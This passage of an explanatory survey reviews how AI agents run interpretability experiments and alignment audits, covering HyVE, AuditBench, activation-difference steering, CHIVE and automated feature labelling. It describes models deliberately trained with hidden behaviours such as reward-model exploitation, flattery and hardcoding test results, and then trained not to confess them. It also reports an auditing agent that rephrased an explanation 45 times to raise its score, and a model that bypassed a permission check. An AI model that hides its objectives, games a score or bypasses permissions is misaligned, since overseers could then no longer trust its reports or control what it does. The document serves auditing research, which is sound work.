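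| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of validation plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent that ran no experiments and called every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator" would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen scored only slightly higher, at 67%. The description scores are a better test, and a description got full marks only if two judges agreed.

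The agents rarely had trouble forming hypotheses, but testing them was harder. On a sample of 17 components, a human rater gave GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini 1.94 out of 2 for basing their hypotheses on what they had observed. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed, whereas Claude's code almost always ran but its plans were often incomplete. The plan ratings are the least reliable numbers in the table, because they come from the same 17 components and the two raters often disagreed (their kappa was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). But a larger set of automated ratings also put GPT-5.4's plans clearly ahead.

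The plan for testing the attention head in the "x" task was incomplete. The hypothesis was that the head reads the "x" signal from earlier tokens and computes the running fraction. The plan was to replace the head's output with its mean and see whether the answer got worse, which tests whether the head is necessary but not how it works. One agent claimed that the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens, when it actually attends equally to all earlier tokens and averages the signal. Mean ablation can't distinguish between these two mechanisms.

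Most of the code errors were mundane, such as getting array shapes wrong, misusing the helpers or TransformerLens, forgetting to put output in the required `result` variable, and miscounting positions because of the start-of-text token. For some models, writing interventions was harder than reading activations. When Khan and colleagues ran only the observation stage, 85% of Qwen's code worked, compared with 46% when they ran only the validation stage. For Gemini, the figures were 80% and 61%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude each did equally well on both stages.

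GPT-5.4 fails 48% of the time, so if its failures were independent, all five attempts would fail in only about 3% of stages. Yet it left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini, largely because its validation code kept failing. Its failures must therefore cluster, presumably because the agent repeats a misunderstanding that the error message doesn't correct. A clearer message or a helper that is harder to misuse would help more than extra attempts.

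Removing a stage of the workflow made the results worse, but not equally for every model:

| Correct task descriptions | Full HyVE | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 25% | 23% | 24% |

The drops for Claude and Gemini are substantial, but those for GPT-5.4 and Qwen are small enough to be due to chance, since GPT-5.4's task score varied by about 4 points between repeated runs on a subset of the tasks. An agent gains little from a validation stage if its validation code doesn't run or its plans don't test the hypothesis.

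### An agent without the workflow

A capable agent won't always run proper experiments without being told to. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code with the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same information, but didn't impose HyVE's stages. Claude Code made a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the target model.

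Claude Code still described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, about 77% of the time. Its tags and role descriptions were worse, and 69% of its code ran without an error, compared with 94% for HyVE. A correct task description is weak evidence that an agent understood the components, because five examples of inputs and outputs are often enough to guess what a small program does. HyVE instructs its agent to trust the examples if they conflict with its findings about the components. An evaluation that scored only task descriptions would not have shown that half of Claude Code's explanations were not backed by a causal test.

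Agents with code access therefore need a rule about evidence as well as the ability to intervene. HyVE's prompt requires at least one intervention in every validation. A designer could enforce such a rule in software by rejecting any claim about a component's causal role that doesn't cite the result of a completed intervention. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have also used agents for open-ended experiments, and Khan and colleagues credit Goodfire's 2025 post *You and your research agent* with practical lessons on the workflow.

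### Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models have two relevant components on average, which makes them much simpler than real language models. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B with sums like "A+B+C=", a task for which earlier research had found a small set of sufficient components. They chose ten components, deliberately including four that appear to carry the answer but hardly affect it, and worked out the correct descriptions with their own interventions.

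Three people rated each description, and the majority decided:

| Agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had described the benchmark tasks best, did worst here. It often judged a component to be causal because the answer was visible in the component's output, which can be misleading. For example, applying the studied model's final matrix to the output of the last MLP, in layer 31, gives the correct answer a high score, but setting that output to zero lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The test covered a single circuit with ten components, so the ranking of the three models could easily change on another circuit.

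Code let Claude test and revise its hypotheses about head 1 in layer 16. Claude observed that the head attends mostly to the third number and proposed that it is the main route by which that number reaches the final token. It rejected this hypothesis when ablating the head didn't reduce accuracy. It then proposed that the head is a backup and ablated it together with two other heads that carry the same number, and accuracy fell sharply. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy was 75% without the main head, 41% without the main head and its first backup, and 12% without those two and head 1 in layer 16.

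`run_patching` can't run that second test, but a fixed function that ablates a group of components together could have. Khan and colleagues didn't test HyVE with fixed functions alone, so we don't know how much its freedom to write code helped or hurt. A reasonable design would offer fixed functions for ordinary patches and ablations, including ones on groups, and keep code for experiments that those functions can't run.

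### Checking a request before it runs

Most of HyVE's code errors couldn't happen with a fixed function, because the designer would have written the array operations and output format once and tested them. The agent could still miscount positions, since it would have to supply them. The documentation of `run_patching` also contains miscounted positions.

Before it uses the GPU, a fixed function can check that the layer exists, that every position lies within its prompt and that each answer word is a single token. Helpers that an agent calls from its own Python code can make the same checks. With a general library, the designer can't know in advance what the code will do, so the checks have to be more generic. NDIF documents a `scan` mode that returns the shapes of activations without running the full model. A scan would catch many of the shape errors that HyVE's agents made, and it wouldn't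 have to count as one of the five attempts.

A shape check can't detect a patch on the wrong token, because activations have the same shape at every token. HyVE's code success rate doesn't count such mistakes either. Claude's 93% means that its code ran, but some of that code may have tested the wrong thing.

An error message should give the agent enough information to fix the problem. From a raw PyTorch error, the agent might learn only that an index is out of range. A better message would read "position 12 is outside prompt 2, which has 11 tokens (0 to 10)" and list the tokens. The nnsight documentation has a table of common errors with their causes and fixes. A designer could put this text in the error message so the agent doesn't have to look it up.

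The agent's code also needs limits on what it can access. HyVE runs this code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, but gives the agent tools for listing and reading files. In a setup like this, the designer has to keep the correct answers and the scoring code out of the folders the agent can read.

### What carries over between calls

HyVE runs each piece of the agent's code in a new process, with the target model loaded but no variables from earlier runs. The agent has to repeat its setup every time, and it can't save an activation in one call and patch it in the next. This uses extra tokens and creates more chances for error.

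That is worth accepting because it keeps one experiment from contaminating the next. In the plain PyTorch version of the "truth" experiment, the last step removes the hook. If the run crashes before that line and the process stays alive, the three neurons stay at 10 in every later experiment, including the baselines, and the agent sees no further error. A new process starts without the hook. nnsight also reduces the risk, because an ordinary intervention ends with its trace. Its `edit` function makes lasting changes, but by default it applies them to a separate version of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

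A tool can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping the unmodified activations from earlier prompts in a read-only store and starting a new process for each intervention. The agent could then refer to a stored activation by name. The tool should also rerun a fixed prompt at the start of each call and check that the output hasn't changed.

Results also need to carry over. In MAIA, the agent chooses which results to pass to `log_experiment`, and only those are available later. The paper's example of a result to log is data that clearly supports or refutes a hypothesis. An agent that favours one hypothesis could easily leave out ambiguous results, so the software should log every run automatically, including failed ones.

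### Budgets and untested hypotheses

HyVE allows up to 20 runs of code per component, five for observation and five for each of three hypotheses. The whole benchmark cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or 21 to 91 cents per component. At those prices, the limits mainly stop an agent from repeating itself without making progress.

HyVE counts a crash caused by a missing variable as one of the agent's five attempts, just like a completed experiment. After five, the agent has to decide with whatever evidence it has. The prompt allows only "support" or "refute", and advises preferring "refute" if the result is ambiguous. An agent whose code never ran would therefore have to reject a hypothesis it hadn't tested. HyVE then adds the rejected hypothesis to the context for the next round and asks the agent to explain why the hypothesis failed. HyVE could lose a correct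 explanation this way, and the risk would be highest with GPT-5.4, which makes sound plans but writes unreliable code.

Two changes would fix this. The tool could allow a third decision, "not tested", which leaves the hypothesis open. It could also count crashes separately from completed experiments, with a limit of perhaps ten crashes before it asks for help or switches to a fixed function. Every return value could also include the remaining budget, so that the agent doesn't spend its last run on an exploratory measurement when it still needs a control. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers, which a "not tested" label would make easy.

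## Steering tools in alignment audits

In an *alignment audit*, the agent searches a whole model for behaviour its developers wouldn't want, instead of explaining a given list of components, as in HyVE. Nobody knows in advance whether a real model has such behaviour, so if the agent reports nothing, the model may be fine or the agent may have missed the problem. To measure an auditor's skill, researchers train a bad behaviour into a model and see whether the auditor can find it without being told about it.

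*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) introduced such tests, called "auditing games". The experimenters taught a model about errors in reward models, which score replies during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also did other things that reward models supposedly favour, including some that its training had never rewarded. Three of four human teams found this hidden objective. A human team can play only once, because it then knows the answer, but researchers can restart an agent any number of times, with and without a tool, and compare how often it succeeds.

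### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic gave this game to an agent with tools for chatting with the target, analysing its training data and examining its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This gain may come from the number of attempts rather than from better reasoning, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time.

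DAIR.AI's summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* lists steering among the agent's tools. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to the agent's success, but this result covers the interpretability tools as a group. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent used these tools to form the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often, then checked it. A list of active features could have suggested the same idea without any intervention, so the result is weak evidence for steering in particular.

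Anthropic also used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. With only one target, it's hard to know whether a tool helps in general or only suits that target.

### AuditBench's 56 targets

AuditBench, the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, has many more targets. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally.

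Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train each behaviour into a model. In transcript distillation, the model is trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it is trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and it then behaves as the documents describe.

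Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the experimenters also trained them not to confess. The milder version of this training uses conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger version, KTO, also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. In their blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without this extra training and about 2% after KTO. For models trained on transcripts, the rates were about 9% and 1%. There are 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of instilling them (documents or transcripts) and the two versions of the training against confession.

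The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always set system prompts, send messages and continue conversations, and most configurations add one more kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool outputs, it has to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A run succeeds if another model judges that any guess matches the true behaviour. Each of the 13 tool configurations gets 896 runs, 16 per target.

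This scoring is lenient, because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. The agent is also told that there is definitely a behaviour to find. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can find a planted behaviour, but not whether it would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

### What the steering call does

In the steering configurations, `sample_with_steering_vector` replaces the ordinary `sample` call and uses a fixed layer and strength. Every message the agent sends therefore gets both a normal reply and a steered one. The steered reply comes from a separate conversation and is capped at 100 tokens. Other white-box tools (those that use the target's internals) are available in addition to ordinary chat, so an agent can ignore them.

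The experimenters tested two types of direction in separate configurations and recomputed both for each target. The honesty vector comes from a single pair of conversations. In both, a system prompt describes a parenting adviser that plays down serious problems, and a user asks whether the adviser is designed to dismiss people's concerns. The adviser admits this in one conversation and denies having any such goals in the other. The vector is the difference between the activations at the last token of each answer.

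The honest answer in this pair is also a confession to a harmful hidden purpose, so the vector may represent confessing at least as much as honesty. A second pair could help separate the two by using an adviser with no such instructions, so that the honest answer is a denial and the dishonest one is a confession. Averaging the differences from the two pairs would then cancel much of what distinguishes a confession from a denial.

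The prefill vector comes from a handful of pairs, each combining a probing question with two openings for the reply. One opening leads towards a confession and breaks off mid-sentence, while the other offers to help. The vector is the average difference in activations at the last token of the openings, so it comes from the point where the model is about to name a hidden aim. The honesty vector comes from the end of a complete confession about one particular aim. This difference may partly explain why the two vectors performed so differently in the audits.

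Sheshadri and colleagues also tried vectors for personas, including a pirate and a cartoonish villain, but left them out of the audits because they revealed less in preliminary tests.

### Results with and without steering

Averaged over all 56 targets, the agent did considerably worse with honesty steering than with chat alone:

| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
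| Best tool, which generates many prompts automatically | 58.0% |

With 896 runs per configuration, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 13 percentage points, although a different set of behaviours could give a different gap. The result is also worse for honesty steering than it appears, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned its strength on 12 of the 56 targets.

A bug in the KTO training data put a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been in 11.2% of training pairs on average. As a result, some models learned to finish their own reply and then write the user's next message. The experimenters noticed this when they scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviours. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and ran the audits again. The agent with chat alone had succeeded about 37% of the time in the earlier audits, and its result changed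 little.

Prefill steering did better than honesty steering and was the second-best white-box tool. On the document-trained models with the milder training against confession, it beat chat alone on 6 of the 14 behaviours. The best white-box tool, an *activation oracle*, beat chat alone on 8. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Prefill and honesty steering used the same call, so the difference between their results must come from the direction and its calibrated strength.

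One model in this group was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. Its results show how much the tools varied:

| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 0 |
| SAE feature labels | 3 |
| Prefill steering | 5 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |

Three successes against none could easily be due to chance. Five against none would happen only about 4% of the time if the tool made no difference, but this is a single target that the experimenters chose as an illustration. So there is some evidence that prefill steering helped here, and much stronger evidence that the activation oracle did.

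In *user sampling*, the target model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool "scaffolded" when a second model also generates the conversations leading up to that message. The agent needed this tool to find contextual optimism. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, the agent tried that role, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and all 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped. Steering changes how a model responds to a prompt, but the agent still has to think of a prompt that triggers the behaviour, and it had no particular reason to claim it worked at Anthropic.

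The comparison with scaffolded tools also doesn't isolate the effect of steering from that of sampling. A scaffolded call runs 20 or 100 generated prompts and returns all the replies, whereas a steering call runs one prompt written by the agent. Ordinary user sampling without the scaffold brought only modest gains, so much of the scaffolded tools' advantage must come from generating the prompts automatically. None of the 13 configurations combined steering with generated prompts. A good next experiment would be to test a call such as `multisample_steered`, which would steer the replies to 20 generated prompts and return them alongside the unsteered ones.

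### Why a tool's evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. For steering, they collected 50 steered replies to a fixed set of probing questions. One model read all the replies at once and made ten guesses. Separately, the judge from the strength calibration, which knew the true behaviour, assessed each reply. They found that tools could do well in these tests and still fail to help the agent, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. They give three explanations for it.

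Agents may not use a tool enough. They typically tried user sampling only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary chat, even when instructed to use it often. They also used some tools badly. For example, when they could write the start of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have said anyway. Underuse can't explain the honesty steering result, though, because every message to the target produced a steered reply.

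The false confessions are a much better explanation, because the agent investigated them instead of continuing a more productive search. If a steered reply confesses to the real behaviour with probability $c$ and to something else with probability $f$, the share of confessions worth following is

$$\frac{c}{c + f}.$$

If $c$ is 5% and $f$ is 20%, only one confession in five is real. An agent that checks confessions in random order then needs five checks on average to find a real one, which uses half of its budget if each check takes 2,500 tokens. Stronger steering can raise $c$ and still make the tool worse if $f$ rises faster.

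Other tools can distract an agent too. One configuration gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated system that probes models for bad behaviour. The agent reliably found the behaviours that appeared in the summaries, but it missed some that it would normally have found through chat. On the hardest targets, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, agents with extra tools often did worse than agents without them.

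The agent may also get the right evidence but fail to form a hypothesis from it. One target cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a fairly strong clue. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for hardcoded results. The judge in the test without an agent had an easier task because it was told what the evidence was supposed to point to.

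A few changes to the steering call and the agent's instructions would address the false confessions. The designer could make steering a separate call, so that the agent can also chat without it. The call could also apply the same type of vector to the original Llama model, with the same PRISM-4 system prompt. Llama has none of the planted behaviours, so if it makes the same confession, the steering is the likely cause. The instructions currently require quotes from PRISM-4's outputs as evidence but don't distinguish steered replies from normal ones. They should tell the agent to treat a steered confession only as a lead, and to reproduce the behaviour in a normal reply before reporting it. Nobody has tested these changes on the benchmark.

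It's also unclear how far the results apply to better agents. Sheshadri and colleagues used one small model as the auditor, and they expect the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Their main results also cover only one base model, with behaviours deliberately added through narrow training. Such training may leave traces that make these models easier to audit than ones whose problems arose by accident.

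### An agent that starts with steered samples

Such traces are the subject of *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, in which Minder and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with the original. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and average the difference in activations at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. For token position $j$,

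$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th text and $N$ is 10,000. The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so this average shows what the fine-tuning changed regardless of the subject.

Steering with this difference makes the fine-tuned model write about its training topic. When the experimenters asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began writing about a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk for better returns. Both replies reveal the subject of the training, although neither states that the model was trained on it, so the agent gets a specific topic to investigate.

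The agent, GPT-5, starts with the stored pairs of steered and normal answers to 20 prompts. It also gets two lists of tokens for each of the five positions. One list comes from applying the model's final matrix to the average difference, and the other from inserting that difference into a short artificial prompt (Patchscope). The agent can then query both models and call `generate_steered` for new steered text, with a budget for each. Finally, it describes what the fine-tuning was for, and a grader that is given the correct answer scores the description from 1 to 5.

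Across 33 fine-tuned models, this agent did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. Two scores between 1 and 5 can't differ by a factor of 30, so the second figure presumably compares how often the agents reached a high score. If so, the chat-only agents reached it at most about 3% of the time. The advantage is large, but the ratio is so high partly because the baseline was close to zero.

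The main comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from steering, because the agent had the steered samples and both token lists, while the chat-only agents had none of them. The agent did use the samples, for example by citing in its report on the cat model that steering turned neutral prompts into replies about animals. But the Patchscope list also included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the agent might have reached the same conclusion without steered text. The Patchscope list for the finance model likewise included "stocks" and "investments".

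Minder and colleagues also compared the steered text with the fine-tuning data without using an agent. They measured the similarity between embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, and found that steering moved the text towards the data in both format and general content. Steering therefore carries useful information of its own. To test whether the agent needs that information, researchers could run it with only the token lists, with only the stored samples, and with the samples plus `generate_steered`. Somebody else chose the prompts for the stored samples, so comparing the last two runs would show whether designing its own steering experiments helps an agent.

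Several differences could explain why these samples came with a large gain while honesty steering did harm in AuditBench. The direction used for these samples represented the training topic rather than a tendency to confess. The agent was given steered answers to 20 varied prompts, so it didn't have to come up with the prompts itself. The agent was also a more capable model. The two studies use different targets and score success differently, so their results don't show which difference mattered most.

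The method also needs the original model, and its results depend on how the fine-tuning was done. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the bias, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. Half of the conversations used to train AuditBench's transcript models were ordinary, so the average difference might reveal less about those models than about the ones trained only on documents. For the same reason, Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

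### Whether reading activations reveals causes

Developers need an audit to find a behaviour and explain what causes it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an agent find the cause. Their system, CHIVE, searches transcripts for unexpected behaviours, none of them planted by the researchers, and investigates each one by editing the prompt.

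For each prompt, CHIVE samples 30 replies from the target model, and an agent flags anything surprising. The agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, in which it changes the prompt, samples again and measures how often the behaviour occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should make the error rarer, which CHIVE can test directly.

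Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results as a test for other agents. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, gets the transcript, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and has to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations:

- an activation oracle
- a natural-language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a written description and learns to do so by reconstructing the activation from that description
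- a sparse autoencoder

No tool improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and persisted when the experimenters tried to get the agents to use the tools better. The result was surprising because all three tools had helped agents in earlier auditing games.

The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between `min` and `max`, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most outputs mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the predictor could usually see in the transcript anyway, but they almost never stated whether one had caused the other. The predictor therefore had to guess from correlations spread over thousands of tokens.

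This fits the results from AuditBench. An activation oracle can be very useful to an agent that doesn't yet know it should ask about AI regulation, but once the agent suspects a specific cause, another description of the model's state doesn't test that suspicion.

With 30 replies before and after an edit, the experiment reliably detects a change from 33% to 67%, but it will often miss a much smaller one. Most of the behaviours tested were also simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations and so suit the tools better. They still regard causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, and recommend checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

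The experiments didn't include steering or any other tool that changes activations, so their negative result doesn't apply to intervention calls. For many of CHIVE's behaviours, an agent wouldn't need such a call, because it could find the answer by renaming the parameters and sampling 30 replies.

Intervention calls are more useful where no edit to the prompt changes only the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a published claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. Rewriting the prompt to make the bypass clearly forbidden would also change the model's instructions, so a change in behaviour wouldn't show what the model had represented under the original prompt. An agent could instead keep the prompt fixed, reduce the activity of a feature that seems to represent permission, and measure whether the bypass becomes rarer. It would also need to test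 random directions as a control.

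## Whether designing its own interventions helps the agent explain features and circuits

Letting an agent design its own interventions is only worthwhile if it leads to better explanations. The alternative is to run a standard set of experiments on each component in advance and have a language model read the results once. Haklay and colleagues compared the two approaches and found no consistent advantage for the agent that designed its own experiments.

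### Chosen and random counterfactuals

They took six tasks whose circuits researchers had already explained in published work. A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour. Two of the tasks used the John and Mary sentences, in different models. The others were tracking which object is in which box, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour, and continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The circuits have 8 to 64 components, which the original papers sort into two to seven groups by function.

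The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, started with 20 example prompts and some readings of the component's activity. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and requested experiments, often on prompts it had written itself. Its instructions required it to make some use of `run_patching`. It made 6,382 tool calls in total, including calls that only read activations, and averaged 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

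In the single-pass version, the same model got results from the same tools on ten of the prompts, with ten counterfactual prompts drawn at random from the task's dataset. It then wrote its explanation without requesting anything else.

GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published group descriptions, and a component counted as correct if its explanation was matched to its own group. Both versions did fairly well, and neither was consistently ahead.

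The single-pass version's random prompt pairs already make a reasonable patching experiment, because prompts in a task's dataset follow the same form and a random pair differs mainly in the names, objects or numbers under study. The agent's own prompts left more room for error. In one published trace, the agent checks whether head 9 in layer 9 also works with verbs other than "give". It uses three new sentences that end in "talked to", "listened to" and "looked at", and requests the attention pattern from token 10 in all three. Counting each word and full stop as one token, the "talked to" sentence is one token longer than the others, so token 10 can't be the last word in every sentence.

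### Problems with the published answers

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison, one being that some of the published answers are questionable. One paper labels a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Of the 40 heads in the box task that supposedly retrieve the correct object, only 12 attended most to it in more than half of 500 examples, and one head attended most to it in just 2%. An agent that described such a head accurately could lose a point.

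The models may also have memorised some answers. Claude correctly named the three name mover heads in the John and Mary circuit, and four other heads that steer them away from the wrong name, when asked about the circuit without any tools. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the circuit. Claude didn't recognise the box circuit, but it guessed an algorithm close to the published one. Guessing is even easier in the task about years, because the published explanation has only two groups, one containing all the MLPs and the other all the attention heads, so knowing a component's type is enough to pick the right group.

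Finally, the score covers only the final explanation. The agent tested head 9 in layer 9 on a sentence about a company and a client, and reported that the head doesn't work for non-human entities. The single-pass version couldn't have discovered this because it only had prompts from the dataset. But the finding doesn't raise the agent's score, because the judge only has to choose a group for the head. The agent's unsupported claim that the head carries position rather than identity probably doesn't lower the score either, since the rest of its description fits the name movers.

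These problems affect both versions, so they don't show that the agent was really better. They could, however, hide a difference. Haklay and colleagues also have a score that doesn't need the published answers. Claude sorted the components into groups based on its own explanations, and the experimenters checked whether heads in the same group were interchangeable, using the weight-swapping distance. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, the score is

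$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is positive if the head fits its own group better. The averages were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
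| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent scored higher on two tasks and the single pass scored higher on three, mostly by less than the variation between runs. So bad labels probably don't fully explain the tie. But this score measures only how the heads are grouped, and a group of similar heads can still have a wrong description.

### Adding noise to the tool results

If Claude had simply recited the published circuit, the tool results wouldn't matter. To test this, Haklay and colleagues shuffled the values in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

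$$\text{returned} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{real} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled}$$

In an attention pattern, for example, the weights stay the same but are assigned to the wrong words. They ran both versions on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small with $\alpha$ at 0 and at six values from 0.5 to 1. For both the agent and the single pass, accuracy hardly changed up to 0.7 and fell clearly above that.

The fall shows that both versions used the results. The flat part is harder to interpret, because a lot of signal survives the mixing. On one prompt, head 9 in layer 9 put 0.81 of its attention on the correct name. If shuffling moves that weight to an unrelated word, then at $\alpha = 0.7$ the correct name keeps about 0.24 and the unrelated word gets about 0.57. Somebody who saw only this prompt would pick the wrong word. Over ten prompts, though, the correct name would stand out each time, while the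 false peak would land on different kinds of words. The models may have noticed this or fallen back on memory when the results were unclear.

Either way, the test suggests that the accuracy score is insensitive to the quality of the evidence. If shuffling half of every result barely lowers the score, a somewhat better choice of counterfactual prompt is unlikely to raise it much. The test also shuffled results from all the tools at once, so the drop in accuracy could come entirely from shuffling the attention patterns and early readings of the output. Shuffling only the patching results would show whether the agent's conclusions depend on its interventions at all.

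### A feature score that leaves out effects

The scoring problem is more obvious for SAE features. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations of 50 features in Gemma-2-2B produced by Delphi, a widely used library that labels features automatically from the texts that activate them. They judged 19 of the explanations inadequate. In seven cases, the explanation described the feature's input when the feature was better understood by its effect on the next token.

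They built an agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, to fix these failures. It could write texts to test a hypothesis, including ones designed to break it, and it had a steering tool that searched for a suitable strength by itself. It could also request a score for a draft explanation. They then compared it with Delphi and with human interpretability researchers, who could test prompts and steer on Neuronpedia. On 27 features, the averages were:

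| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

The post's summary gives scores of 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. These figures exaggerate the gap because 58% is the humans' detection score alone, while the other two are averages of all three scores. The humans still came last on both detection and the three-score average.

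For detection, a language model reads the explanation and predicts which sentences activate the feature. For fuzzing, it makes the same kind of prediction about highlighted tokens. Neither test changes the feature, so knowing what the feature causes helps only if it also helps to predict when the feature is active. For one feature, a human wrote that it "anticipates the next token being related to applications". This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. To use the human's explanation, the model would have to predict which sentences are about to mention an application, which is much harder than spotting a word.

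Even detail about the input can lower the score. On another feature, the explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human explanations better, but they also set the criteria for that judgement. Nobody tested whether the human explanations predict the effects of steering more accurately.

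The agent rarely used the steering tool because the results didn't improve its score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then, without running another experiment, rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain about 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. A designer who includes a scoring tool should therefore expect it to determine which other tools the agent uses.

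Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit the scores, since many have no clean one-sentence explanation. The best available score did fall from 91.6% for features concentrated on one token to 76.7% for the most diffuse ones. But such a limit should leave the humans and the agent with about the same scores, so it doesn't explain why the humans scored 23 points lower on detection. That gap more plausibly comes from a mismatch between the score and what the humans were trying to explain.

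### InterpAgent's gains over a single pass

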